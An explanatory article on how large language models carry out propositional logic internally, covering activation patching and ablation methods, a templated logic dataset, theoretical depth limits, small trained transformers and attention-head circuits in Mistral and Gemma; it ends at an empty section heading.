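# How large language models organise propositional reasoning internally: layer phases, boundary tokens, returns to the facts and specialised heads

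## Logic problems, transformers and how researchers intervene in them

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false and the words that join them, chiefly "and", "or" and "not". Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can solve small logic problems without writing out intermediate steps. Given the text "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is", a capable model continues with "True". The model may have worked out the values of the parts and combined them, or it may have relied on regularities in the wording that happen to favour the right answer. The answer alone reveals little about which method it used. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to tell such possibilities apart by recording a network's internal activity and deliberately changing it.

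The most direct study of these problems is *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Yan and Pan (2026). They worked mainly with Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download, and they make four claims about it. First, early layers of the network deal mainly with the facts, middle layers with the logical expression and late layers with the final question (staged computation). Second, information collects at the tokens that close a segment of the prompt, such as the last token of the expression. Third, later layers still draw on the stated facts after the network has first encoded them (fact retrospection). Fourth, components called attention heads have specialised roles. Because these claims are about where information sits in the network and when it moves, the evidence for them comes from experiments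 on the network's internal states.

### One-hop and two-hop problems

A propositional variable is a letter that stands for a statement and has one of two values, True or False. "Not A" has the opposite value to A. "A and B" is true only when both are true. "A or B" is true when one or both are true.

Solving the opening example by hand takes three small steps. A is True, so "not A" is False. B is False, so "not B" is True. C is therefore "False or True", which is True. Changing only the fact about B reverses the answer. If the prompt states that B is True, then "not B" is False, both sides of the "or" are False, and C is False.

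This is a one-hop problem because the answer comes from evaluating one expression directly from the stated facts. The letter C only names that expression. Logical operations, such as the two negations and the "or" in this example, do not count as hops.

In a two-hop problem, the solver must derive an intermediate truth value before the answer. For example, a prompt might read "P is True, Q is False, R = (P and Q), S is False. R or S is". The solver first works out that R is False, because "True and False" is False. "R or S" is then "False or False", which is False. If Q were True, R and the answer would both be True.

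Some problems with this form need only one hop in practice. If S were True, "R or S" would be True whatever the value of R, so a solver could ignore the definition of R. Chen and colleagues build their two-hop problems by joining a derived variable to a stated "gate" variable with "and" or "or". The gate alone determines the answer when it is true in an "or" problem or false in an "and" problem. A correct answer in those cases is no evidence that the model derived the intermediate value.

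### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In Qwen3, the compact prompt "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not", is sixteen tokens long. Counting from 0, the value of A is at position 2, the value of B at position 6, the closing bracket at 14 and the final "is" at 15.

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3-14B has 40; Llama-3.1-8B (from Meta) and Mistral-7B (from the French company Mistral AI) have 32 each. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes something and adds the result:

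new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, a fact encoded in layer 3 can remain available in layer 30, unless the layers between have overwritten or cancelled it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

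Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head scores the positions it may read, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. At the final "is", for example, a head might put most of its weight on position 6 and so copy the value of B from there. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,152 in total.

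The other part of each layer is the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron). It transforms the vector at each position using only the information already gathered there. The value of B can therefore influence the final "is" only through attention. A head at "is" may read the value directly from position 6, or the closing bracket may collect it first and a head at "is" may then read it from the bracket. Much of the disagreement about how models solve these problems is about which of these routes they use, and at what depth.

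The causal mask limits every attention head in these models, so a token position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The tokens of an expression can therefore gather the values of A and B only when the facts come first. If the expression comes first, any evaluation has to happen at a later position. This restriction also affects accuracy well outside logic. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares multiple-choice prompts that put the background text before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. Accuracy was more than 14 percentage points higher with the background text first, across a wide range of models and datasets. The paper attributes the gap to the causal mask, which prevents the options from attending to text that comes after them.

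### Restoring and removing activations

An activation is any internal value the network computes for a given input, such as a residual stream vector or the output of one head. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the answer moves. It needs a matched pair of prompts. In the running example the clean prompt has B False and the correct answer is True; the corrupted prompt is identical except that B is True, and the correct answer is False. The experimenter passes text through the network three times:

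1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record how strongly the model favours each answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean counterpart, say the residual stream at the closing bracket on entry to layer 15. Every later computation then proceeds from the altered vector.

If the output moves back towards True, the vector at the closing bracket in that layer already contained information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third pass for every layer and position maps where the difference made by B appears. For a sixteen-token prompt in Qwen3-8B, the map has 576 entries.

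The architecture determines some entries in the map. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the vector for B's value, so copying that vector turns the corrupted input into the clean one and fully restores the clean answer. The causal mask keeps the changed word from affecting earlier positions, so their vectors are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect at any layer. The rest of the map is informative because it shows where the difference moves from B's position to later positions.

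Mean ablation works in the opposite direction, starting from the clean prompt, which the model answers correctly. It replaces an activation with an average to remove the specific information the activation carries. To test whether the MLP in layer 5 does something important for the facts, the experimenter runs the clean prompt as far as that MLP, averages its output over all positions in the prompt, and substitutes this average for the real output at each position in "A is True, B is False". The run then continues as normal. Chen and colleagues apply this procedure to whole blocks of the prompt (facts, expression and query), ablating the MLP outputs, the attention outputs or both. For a single attention head, they instead average over a balanced set of clean prompts and insert the result at every position.

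Replacing outputs with an average disrupts the model less than replacing them with zero, which researchers also do. Later layers may never have received an all-zero output during training, so a collapse after zero ablation can reflect general disruption more than the loss of any particular information. An average taken within a prompt still includes the outputs at the fact positions, so it retains a trace of the facts. Ablating one layer also leaves in place everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. A weak effect in layer 20 therefore shows that the model could do without what that layer would have added at those positions, but not that the facts have stopped mattering by then.

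### The probability difference and its shift

Both kinds of experiment need a number for how far the answer moved. Chen and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the two words "True" and "False", rescale them to sum to one, and subtract:

PD = P(True) − P(False)

When the correct answer is False, they reverse the sign, so a higher value always means more support for the correct answer. The probability difference shift, dPD, is the value after an intervention minus the value before it. The earlier value comes from the untouched corrupted run in patching and from the untouched clean run in mean ablation. In patching, the score measures support for the clean prompt's answer.

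The following numbers are invented for the running example, where the clean answer is True.

| Run | P(True) | P(False) | PD | dPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 | |
| Corrupted prompt, closing bracket restored | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.90 |
| Clean prompt, facts ablated in one layer | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Restoring the bracket here recovers 0.90 of the 1.50 difference between the corrupted and clean runs. The ablation reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.50, but the model would still choose "True", so a large dPD doesn't necessarily mean that the answer changed.

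An alternative measure, the logit difference, subtracts the raw score for "False" from the raw score for "True". PD equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the logit difference, so it changes quickly when the two scores are close and very little when they are far apart. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 lifts PD from 0 to about 0.76, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds only about 0.004. PD therefore keeps a few prompts with very large logit differences from dominating an average, but it hides changes within those prompts. Because PD considers only two words, it also cannot detect when an intervention makes the model produce something other than "True" or "False".

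### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the clean answer while the rest of the input remains corrupted. Even a sufficient vector depends on the remaining layers to process it. Patching also reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. The words "not" and "or" are the same in both versions of the example, so a component that identifies the operator produces the same output in both, and copying that output across has no effect even if the component is essential.

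Ablation tests necessity. If removing the specific content of an activation weakens the model's support for the correct answer, the model was depending on that content. Unlike patching, ablation can expose components that handle the operators or the grammar. It is also less specific, because a head that only keeps the model answering "True" or "False" may look important too.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. If two positions hold copies of B's value and later layers can use either one, restoring one copy might be enough to shift the answer, while removing one would do little because the other remains. If later layers respond only when two signals arrive together, removing either would be damaging, but restoring just one would have no effect. Redundancy makes an ablation look harmless even when the information matters a great deal, so finding no effect is usually weaker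 evidence than finding one.

### The PropLogic-MI dataset

Natural text varies in too many ways for experiments like these, so Chen and colleagues built a dataset from templates, PropLogic-MI, which covers eleven categories of logical rule. In the one-hop examples below, the facts come first.

| Rule category | Equivalence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | P and True = P | A is True, A and True is |
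| Domination | P and False = False | A is True, A and False is |
| Idempotent | P and P = P | A is False, A or A is |
| Double negation | not (not P) = P | A is True, (not (not A)) is |
| Excluded middle | P or not P = True | A is True, A or not A is |
| Contradiction | P and not P = False | A is False, A and not A is |
| Commutative | P and Q = Q and P | A is True, B is False, A and B is |
| Associative | (P and Q) and R = P and (Q and R) | A is True, B is True, C is False, (A and B) and C is |
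| Distributive | P and (Q or R) = (P and Q) or (P and R) | A is True, B is False, C is True, A and (B or C) is |
| De Morgan | not (P and Q) = not P or not Q | A is True, B is False, (not A or not B) is |
| Absorption | P and (P or Q) = P | A is True, B is False, A and (A or B) is |

The rule names describe the shape of an expression, not a step the model has to take. A model can evaluate "not A or not B" without using De Morgan's law, and the commutative example is an ordinary "and". Success across the eleven categories shows that a model can evaluate varied expressions, but not that it can recognise when two expressions are equivalent.

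The dataset holds 20,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, of which 9,523 are one-hop and 10,477 two-hop. Each pair exists in fact-first order, with the facts before the expression, and in expression-first order, with the facts after it. The generator draws variable names at random from the capital letters other than T and F, and every prompt ends with the instruction "Answer with one word only: True or False."

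To corrupt a prompt, the generator searches for changes to the stated facts that reverse the correct answer. Changing one fact is usually enough, but if P is True, Q is False, R is defined as "not (P and Q)" and S is True, then making "R or S" false requires changing both Q and S. In 192 one-hop pairs, the generator replaces the expression instead of changing the facts, because expressions such as "A or not A" have the same value whatever A is.

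The figure of 192 is the number of different prompts the templates allow for expressions with a constant value. There are four such expressions ("A and False", "A or True", "A or not A", "A and not A"), 24 usable letters and two values for the fact. By the same arithmetic, identity, idempotent and double negation could supply at most 240 more. If the templates above are the full set, about 95% of the one-hop pairs must come from the other five categories, so one-hop averages over the whole dataset mostly reflect expressions with two or three variables rather than the simplest rules.

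Before intervening on a model, Chen and colleagues keep only the pairs that it answers correctly in both the clean and the corrupted version. These pairs form the dual-correct pool. Without this filter, patching would often compare two wrong answers, or two runs with the same answer. A model that always outputs "True" contributes nothing to the pool, because it gets exactly one prompt in each pair right. The filter is less effective against lucky guesses, since independent coin flips would get both prompts right a quarter of the time.

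For Qwen3-8B, the pool contains 15,087 pairs in fact-first order and 10,777 in expression-first order. Across all models and orders, between about 35% and 77% of pairs are kept. The experiments sample 3,000 prompts from these pools for block ablation and 1,000 for patching single positions. Their results describe how models compute when they succeed. Comparisons between models or between orders are also partly comparisons between different sets of problems.

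### The first version of the study

Chen and colleagues posted a much smaller version of the study on 7 January 2026. It used 370 samples, 74 one-hop and 296 two-hop, of which only 224 passed the filter, including just 42 one-hop samples. It tested only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B; the revision added Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the comparison between prompt orders. The early version measured effects by logit difference and ablated MLP outputs by setting them to zero, which Chen and colleagues called "MLP zero-patching" although it restores nothing from another run. It already made the four main claims. The revision tests them on far more material and with a less disruptive ablation, so its numbers deserve more weight where the two versions differ.

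### What an expression-first prompt looks like

All the templates printed in the revised study put the facts first, and its descriptions of the expression-first layout are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues do clearly report that patching the last token of the expression has no effect in the expression-first order, which they attribute to the model processing text from left to right. The patch would have no effect if the whole expression came before the facts, because the expression's vectors would then be the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

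Taken literally, the same description conflicts with the reported results for the query token, the "is" that asks for the answer. It says this token is the last "is" in a fact-first prompt and the first "is" in an expression-first prompt. An expression-first prompt would then read "(not A or not B) is, A is True, B is False", followed by the instruction to answer in one word. The query token would come before the facts, as the expression does, so patching it could have no more effect than patching the expression. But Chen and colleagues report that the query token has the largest effect of any token type in the late layers, in both orders. The pairs with a replaced expression cannot explain this, because they make up less than 1% of the dataset and none of them is two-hop.

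A layout such as "C = (not A or not B), A is True, B is False. C is" would fit the measurements, since its query token comes after the facts, but it contradicts the statement that the query token is the first "is". Alternatively, the literal layout may be right, and the analysis may have attached the query label to a later token, perhaps one in the closing instruction. The measurements require a position after the facts in either case, so it is safest to read "query token" that way in the expression-first patching results. The ablation results do not depend on the token's position in the same way. Replacing activations with an average changes them at any position, so ablating a query token that precedes the facts can still alter the output.

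## What theory and small trained transformers show is possible

The problems in PropLogic-MI take only a few dependent steps, far fewer than the number of layers in the models that Chen and colleagues tested, so many algorithms could solve them within that depth. Theoretical work establishes which of these algorithms a network of a given depth could carry out, and experiments on small models trained for a single task show which ones those models learn.

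### Why each dependent lookup costs a layer

An example of a reasoning chain is "A is True, B = A, C = B, D = C, E = D, F = E, G = F, H = G. H is". Without the punctuation and connecting words, it is a list of pairs (A True, B A, C B and so on up to H G) followed by the query H. Finding the answer takes eight lookups, from H to G, from G to F and so on down to A, then from A to True. In this section, a hop means one lookup. In PropLogic-MI, by contrast, a one-hop problem can require separate lookups for two or three facts.

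All the heads in a layer read the vectors that the previous layer produced. A head at the query can search for the definition of G only once the query's vector contains G. If a head in layer 2 retrieves G, the next search can start in layer 3 at the earliest. Extra heads in layer 2 do not speed this up, because the query vector they read does not yet contain G.

The first lookup also needs a preparatory layer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) assumes that one position can attend to another only if the two already share some information. The query H shares nothing useful with the token G in the pair "H G". A head in layer 1 can fix this by copying each token's left-hand neighbour into the token's vector, which requires only information about position. The token G then carries the label H, so a head at the query can find it in layer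 2 and copy G. This takes one layer for the labels and one for each hop, or k + 1 layers for k hops, so the chain above needs nine.

### Pointer doubling

Apart from the labelling, sequential lookup happens entirely at the query. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer needs far fewer layers if every position follows its own part of the chain at the same time.

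Layer 1 adds the same labels as before. After layer 2, every position holds a pointer one hop back, so the query points to G and the token G in "H G" points to F. In layer 3, each position copies the pointer stored at the position it points to. The query now points two hops back, to F, and F points two hops further, to D. Copying F's pointer in layer 4 takes the query four hops back, to D. By then D points four hops further, to True, so copying D's pointer in layer 5 takes the query all eight hops.

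| Layer | Query holds, sequential lookup | Query holds, pointer doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H |
| 2 | G (1 hop) | G (1 hop) |
| 3 | F (2 hops) | F (2 hops) |
| 4 | E (3 hops) | D (4 hops) |
| 5 | D (4 hops) | True (8 hops) |
| 6 | C (5 hops) | |
| 7 | B (6 hops) | |
| 8 | A (7 hops) | |
| 9 | True (8 hops) | |

The construction needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down, and each layer has one head. Six layers are enough for 31 hops, whereas sequential lookup covers only five hops with the same number of layers. If k is not a power of two, each position carries a second pointer that combines the jumps it needs, so six hops become a jump of two and a jump of four.

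The two methods would leave different traces in a network. Sequential lookup returns to the stated facts in layer after layer and keeps its intermediate results at the query. Doubling builds up partial results at positions throughout the prompt, and most of them are never used in the answer.

To test whether models learn doubling through training, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens and problems of up to sixteen hops. The two-layer model learned one hop, and each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow, up to sixteen with six layers. The attention patterns were close to the construction. On one sixteen-hop example, heads in layers 2 to 6 of the six-layer model matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, compared with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the construction. A four-layer model, which is too shallow for sixteen hops,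 had no such clear pattern after layer 2 and got 61% of the tokens wrong. These sequences used only four different symbols, which makes some answers easier to infer without following the chain.

Because of the causal mask, the order of the statements can change how many reasoning steps a model can complete. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer model solved three-step problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. The paper's analysis predicts that three layers can solve four-step problems only when the statements appear in certain orders. It identifies prompts where the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth, so its position can read both neighbours in the chain.

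### What fixed depth rules out

Doubling is close to the best possible if a conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log N to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles half its size. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. Under this conjecture, the depth a transformer needs must therefore grow with log k, unless the network becomes much wider. Muşat instead uses the assumption about shared information to show that following D links takes at least log₃(2D) layers, which means at least three layers for eight links. This bound ignores the causal mask and assumes that a vector can hold any amount of information, so real networks may need more layers.

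A separate limit applies to evaluating arbitrary Boolean formulas, the general form of the problems in PropLogic-MI. Sanford and colleagues, citing results from circuit complexity, describe this as impossible for transformers whose depth stays constant as the input grows. The usual argument places constant-depth transformers with limited numerical precision in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of moderate size can solve using gates that count their true inputs. Formula evaluation is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If such a transformer could evaluate every formula, the two classes would be equal, so the impossibility rests on the assumption that they differ.

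Neither limit affects short expressions. With sequential lookup, a two-hop PropLogic-MI problem could fit into three or four layers: one to label the facts, one to evaluate the derived variable, and one or two to combine it with the gate. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also covers recall of world knowledge, describes depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write out. Depth may be the main bottleneck for long chains, but it cannot explain how a 36-layer model divides up a problem this small.

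Writing out the steps relaxes the limit, because every new token gives the model another pass through its layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even one-layer models can learn to find paths in trees this way.

### Learning sequential lookup

Training a small model from scratch on one task can show that a mechanism is learnable, but not that a pretrained language model uses it. A pretrained model has learned from ordinary text, has far more layers and heads, and may have picked up other ways to reach the same answer.

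The simplest case is two hops. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on prompts containing five separate chains. Each chain had two pairs, source–bridge and bridge–end. The prompt closed with one of the sources, and the model had to produce the end of that chain.

For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to guess among the five ends. Guo and colleagues traced this to attention, which raised the scores of symbols that came second in a pair and lowered the scores of those that came first. Each bridge appears once in each position, so the two effects cancelled out, while the ends kept a positive score. After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped to 100%. By then the model was using sequential lookup. Layer 1 labelled the second symbol of each pair with the first, layer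 2 brought the correct bridge to the query, and layer 3 used the bridge to find the end. Skipping all the MLP layers made almost no difference.

To test what caused the jump, Guo and colleagues simulated training in a system that had no way to guess and only three parameters, one for the strength of each attention step. Its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped suddenly as all three parameters rose together. This supports the view that forming the lookup circuit causes the jump.

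Guo and colleagues found that training favoured sequential lookup, although the model could have learned a version of doubling in which layer 2 copies each chain's source to its end and layer 3 matches the query directly against that source. Doubling would not have saved any layers, because both methods take three for two hops. Sanford and colleagues trained models on more hops than sequential lookup could handle, and those models learned something close to doubling.

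Guo and colleagues also tested pretrained models. When they added one irrelevant chain to the prompt, the probability that Llama2-7B gave the correct end fell by half, as it would if the model were guessing between the two ends. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, the model also handled prompts with four. Sequential lookup would generalise this way, but other mechanisms might too, and the test measured only outputs. Not all pretrained models guess. Muşat gave large language models several interleaved chains of the form "a = 3. b = a. c = b", asked for only the answer, and found near-perfect accuracy on chains of up to five equations.

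### Working back from a goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines what a trained model does when a chain has more steps than its layers can look up in sequence. The prompt lists the edges of a sixteen-node tree as parent–child pairs, followed by a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. The model had six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

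At a fork, the edges leaving the current node do not show which branch contains the goal. But every node has only one parent, so working back from the goal involves no choices, and the model learned to do this. Layer 1 copies each parent into its child's position and the goal into the final position. In each later layer, a head finds the edge that leads into the node it has reached and copies that node's parent. This climbs one level per layer, so six layers can climb five edges.

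Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. They replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The model kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the model stores intermediate results at commas and other tokens whose original content it no longer needs. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. From each one, the model works back from some other node in the tree, in parallel with the main search, and later joins the pieces of path at the final position. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, recovered these pieces from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of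 about 93%. Replacing the register activations with those from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges and little effect at five, but it significantly weakened the model's predictions on longer paths.

Chen and colleagues likewise report that information collects at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as a closing bracket. The register tokens show that training can produce such storage, but they do not store the segment they close. The node a register token starts from depends largely on the token's position in the prompt and is often set before the goal appears.

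As a fallback, the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. Each edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, much like the cancellation in the guessing stage of Guo and colleagues' model. The heads skip edges that leave the current node, so the scores of its children are not lowered, and those that are themselves parents score higher. The model can thus produce a correct next step without having found the path to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues limited their analysis to prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, and leave open whether language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

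### Selecting the relevant chain

Neither of these tasks contains "and" or "or". *A Implies B* (2024) comes closer to propositional reasoning. It trains three-layer, three-head models that have attention but no MLP layers. Each prompt contains two chains of rules, one with a logical operator ("K implies D. V implies E. D or E implies A") and one without ("P implies T. T implies S"). The prompt then gives the truth values of K, V and P and asks about A or S. The model must write a short proof, starting with a fact that settles the answer. The three-layer, three-head design was the smallest tested to reach 100% accuracy, after training on two million examples.

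The analysis concentrates on the first token of the proof, because the model must choose the right chain and fact before it writes anything. In layer 2, attention adds a signal at the query position that indicates which chain the question concerns. For the simple chain, layer 3 then directs more than 90% of its attention to the query position, and a linear classifier could already read the answer from the layer 2 residual stream with over 97% accuracy. For the chain with an operator, layer 3 directs less than 5% of its attention to the query position and attends to the rules and facts instead.

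Interventions confirmed that the signal controls this switch. Subtracting it from prompts about the simple chain made the model give the correct first token for the other chain. Adding it to prompts about the operator chain moved attention to the query position, but in more than 90% of cases the model did not produce the simple chain's answer, possibly because it had not worked that answer out. When the question concerned the operator chain, no classifier recovered the simple chain's answer from any layer or position with more than 33% accuracy.

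For the operator chain, the first two layers supply a variable that is False if the operator is "and", or True if it is "or". This is only a partial answer, because the variable can decide the result by itself but may belong to the wrong chain. Layer 3 identifies the two variables that start the relevant chain and selects the correct one. Exactly how it does this is uncertain, but it depends on the earlier layers. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream at the answer position with that of a prompt with the opposite operator cut accuracy from 100% to about 71%. Evaluation and selection therefore overlap within a few layers, whereas the pretrained models in the same paper divide the steps among more specialised heads.

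### Different circuits from the same training

A mechanism that fits within a network's depth may still be hard to learn. Muşat trained models with one to eight layers to follow three links and output only the final symbol, and all of them failed. Models that also had to output the intermediate symbols could learn the task, and they always learned the earlier links first.

Muşat then trained three twelve-layer models, with one head per layer, using the same recipe. All three solved three-link problems with very little error. In each, the first useful head joined the two symbols of a pair, as in the models of Guo and Brinkmann, but the rest of the circuit was very different. Each model used four heads although three would have been enough, and most of the remaining heads did nothing useful. Brinkmann and colleagues cite similar findings by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who showed that small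 changes in training settings or starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, got consistent results from different random starting points. Their model had only three heads, which leaves few ways to complete two hops. A model with twelve layers has many more ways to do so, and a pretrained model such as Qwen3-8B has far more still. So a circuit found in one pretrained model may not reappear in another, even if both give the same answers.

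## The circuit for implication problems in Mistral and Gemma

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, compared the circuits of two pretrained models from different companies, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. A circuit is a small set of components, with the information flow between them, that accounts for a behaviour. They later added the larger Gemma-2-27B and renamed the paper *A Implies B*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The paper contrasts these pretrained models with three-layer models trained only on logic problems. In all three pretrained models, they found attention heads that carry out the same four steps, though not in exactly the same way.

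### The problem and its first answer token

Each problem has two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The prompt asks for the truth value of C or of E, and the model has to reply with a minimal proof. For C, the proof states that A is true, repeats the rule and concludes that C is true. For E, it starts from D. Because an implication runs in one direction only, the expected answer would be that C is undetermined if A and B were both false, whereas an expression in PropLogic-MI always has a value.

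The conclusion is always true in the problems used for the circuit analysis, so the last word of the proof reveals little. As with the three-layer models, Hong and colleagues study the first token instead, which here is the letter A or D. To produce A, the model has to find the rule that ends in C, find the facts about A and B, and pick whichever letter is true.

Exactly one of A and B is true, so a question about C has only one correct first token. D is always true as well, because otherwise the true one of A and B would be the only true fact, and the model could choose it without using the rules. The model can still take a shortcut by ignoring the operator that joins A and B. It is always "or" in these problems, so choosing the true premise of the right rule always works.

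The prompt also contains solved examples, six for Mistral-7B and four for Gemma-2-9B, with equal numbers for each rule. On 400 problems, Mistral-7B correctly answered 96% of questions about E and 70% of questions about C. Both questions require finding the rule, but only the question about C requires choosing between two premises, so Mistral probably fails most often at that choice. Gemma-2-9B scored above 83%. For Gemma-2-27B, the main text reports 86% accuracy, but an appendix describes accuracy as nearly perfect.

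### Changing only the question

To find the components involved, Hong and colleagues replaced C with E in the question and changed nothing else. This changes the correct first token of the proof from A to D. The two runs first differ at the changed letter, and only attention can carry that difference to the final colon, where the model predicts that token.

They patched one component at a time from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the model's preference moved from A to D. With Δ standing for the logit of D minus the logit of A, the score is

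score = (Δ patched − Δ original) / (Δ altered − Δ original)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model now favours D as strongly as on the altered prompt. Most experiments used 60 pairs of prompts.

In Mistral-7B, only a small set of attention heads and the first MLP layer scored well above zero. Hong and colleagues attribute the MLP layer's effect to the basic encoding of the changed letter and leave the exact role of the MLPs to later work. An MLP layer that processes the facts the same way regardless of the question would score zero here, even if it were important.

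The search can also miss heads. In Mistral-7B, each set of four neighbouring heads shares its key and value vectors (explained below), and when the experimenters patched one head, the others in its set could preserve the old answer. Patching whole sets revealed two more heads in layer 9 that had scored low individually.

A high score shows that a head matters, but not how. To find out how, Hong and colleagues patched the three kinds of vector a head uses. The query vector comes from the position where the head is acting and specifies what to look for. The key vectors come from the positions the head can read, and the more closely a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. The value vectors hold the content that the head copies. If changing the question affects the head through its query vector, the head attends to a different position, whereas a change through the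 value vectors leaves its attention in the same place but alters the content it copies.

### Four families of heads

The table lists the heads Hong and colleagues identified in Gemma-2-9B, where (19,11) means head 11 in layer 19.

| Family | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Vector that carries the changed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | (19,11), (21,7), (22,5), (23,12) | Letter in the question | End of the relevant rule | Query |
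| Rule-moving | (20,7), (23,6), (24,15) | Final colon | Letter in the question and the two tokens after it | Value |
| Fact-processing | (24,5), (25,7), (26,0), (26,12) | Final colon | Relevant fact | Query |
| Decision | (28,12), (30,9) | Final colon | Correct letter in the rule and the fact | Query |

When the question is about C, head (19,11) attends from the C in the question to the C at the end of "A or B implies C" and the full stop after it. These tokens come last in the rule, so they can already hold information about A, B and "or". The head can therefore bring a summary of the rule to the question. Its counterpart in Mistral-7B, head (12,9), places 93% of its attention on the concluding letter alone. (The attention percentages here leave out attention to the solved examples.)

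Swapping the two rules, so that "D implies E" comes first, tests this interpretation. The answer stays the same, but key vectors copied from the reordered prompt should direct a rule-locating head to the wrong rule. In Gemma-2-9B, this patch weakened the preference for the correct answer, as expected. In Mistral-7B, over 200 prompts, the three sets of keys that raised the model's error most when patched were those of the rule-locating heads. Patching another set, in layer 15, also raised the error noticeably. The heads that use this set also locate the rule, though less precisely, and the experiment that changed the question had not identified them.

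Head (23,6) acts at the final colon and attends to the letter in the question, the full stop after it and the word "Answer". It attends to the same tokens whichever rule the question concerns, but its value vectors change with the rule. Hong and colleagues conclude that it moves the information about the rule to the colon. In Mistral-7B, head (13,11) places 54% of its attention on the letter in the question, about ten times as much as on any other token. Neither the rule swap nor the fact swap tests this family of heads separately, so the interpretation relies on their attention staying fixed while their value vectors change. Moving begins before locating has finished, since head (20,7) comes before three of the four rule-locating heads.

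Head (26,12) also acts at the colon, where it gives the relevant fact more weight than the other facts. Heads (24,5) and (25,7) also attend to the question and the colon, perhaps to pick up information about the rule, but Hong and colleagues did not confirm this. In Mistral-7B, the three fact-processing heads place between 56% and 80% of their attention on the facts and tend to attend less to false ones.

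To test this family, Hong and colleagues exchanged the truth values of A and B, which changes the first token of the proof from A to B. Because this changes the facts, the key vectors there should carry the new information. In Mistral-7B, only one set of keys had a large effect, with a score of about 0.34, and two of the three fact-processing heads use it. In Gemma-2-9B, four sets stood out. Head (26,12) uses one, and heads (25,7) and (25,6) share another. Head (23,13), which Hong and colleagues had left out of the circuit, uses a third. It finds the relevant fact reliably when the question is about E, but not when it is about C.

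Head (30,9) attends from the colon to the correct letter in both the rule and the fact, and to little else. In Mistral-7B, when the model answers correctly, the two largest attention weights of head (19,8) always fall on those two positions. After the truth values were exchanged, patching this head's query vector at the colon gave a score of about 0.28, while patching the decision heads' keys in the facts had little effect. So the decision heads do not seem to read the truth values themselves, and the query vector at the colon already specifies which letter to find.

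Chen and colleagues sort the heads of Qwen3 differently, into groups that include splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads. In their staged account, the model also processes the facts before the expression, whereas Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, finds the rule in layers 19 to 23 and then uses it to select a fact in layers 24 to 26. Both accounts can be right if the model encodes the facts early and reads them from the final position much later. Hong and colleagues' experiments measure when that reading happens but provide little evidence about the first encoding.

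### Are thirteen heads enough?

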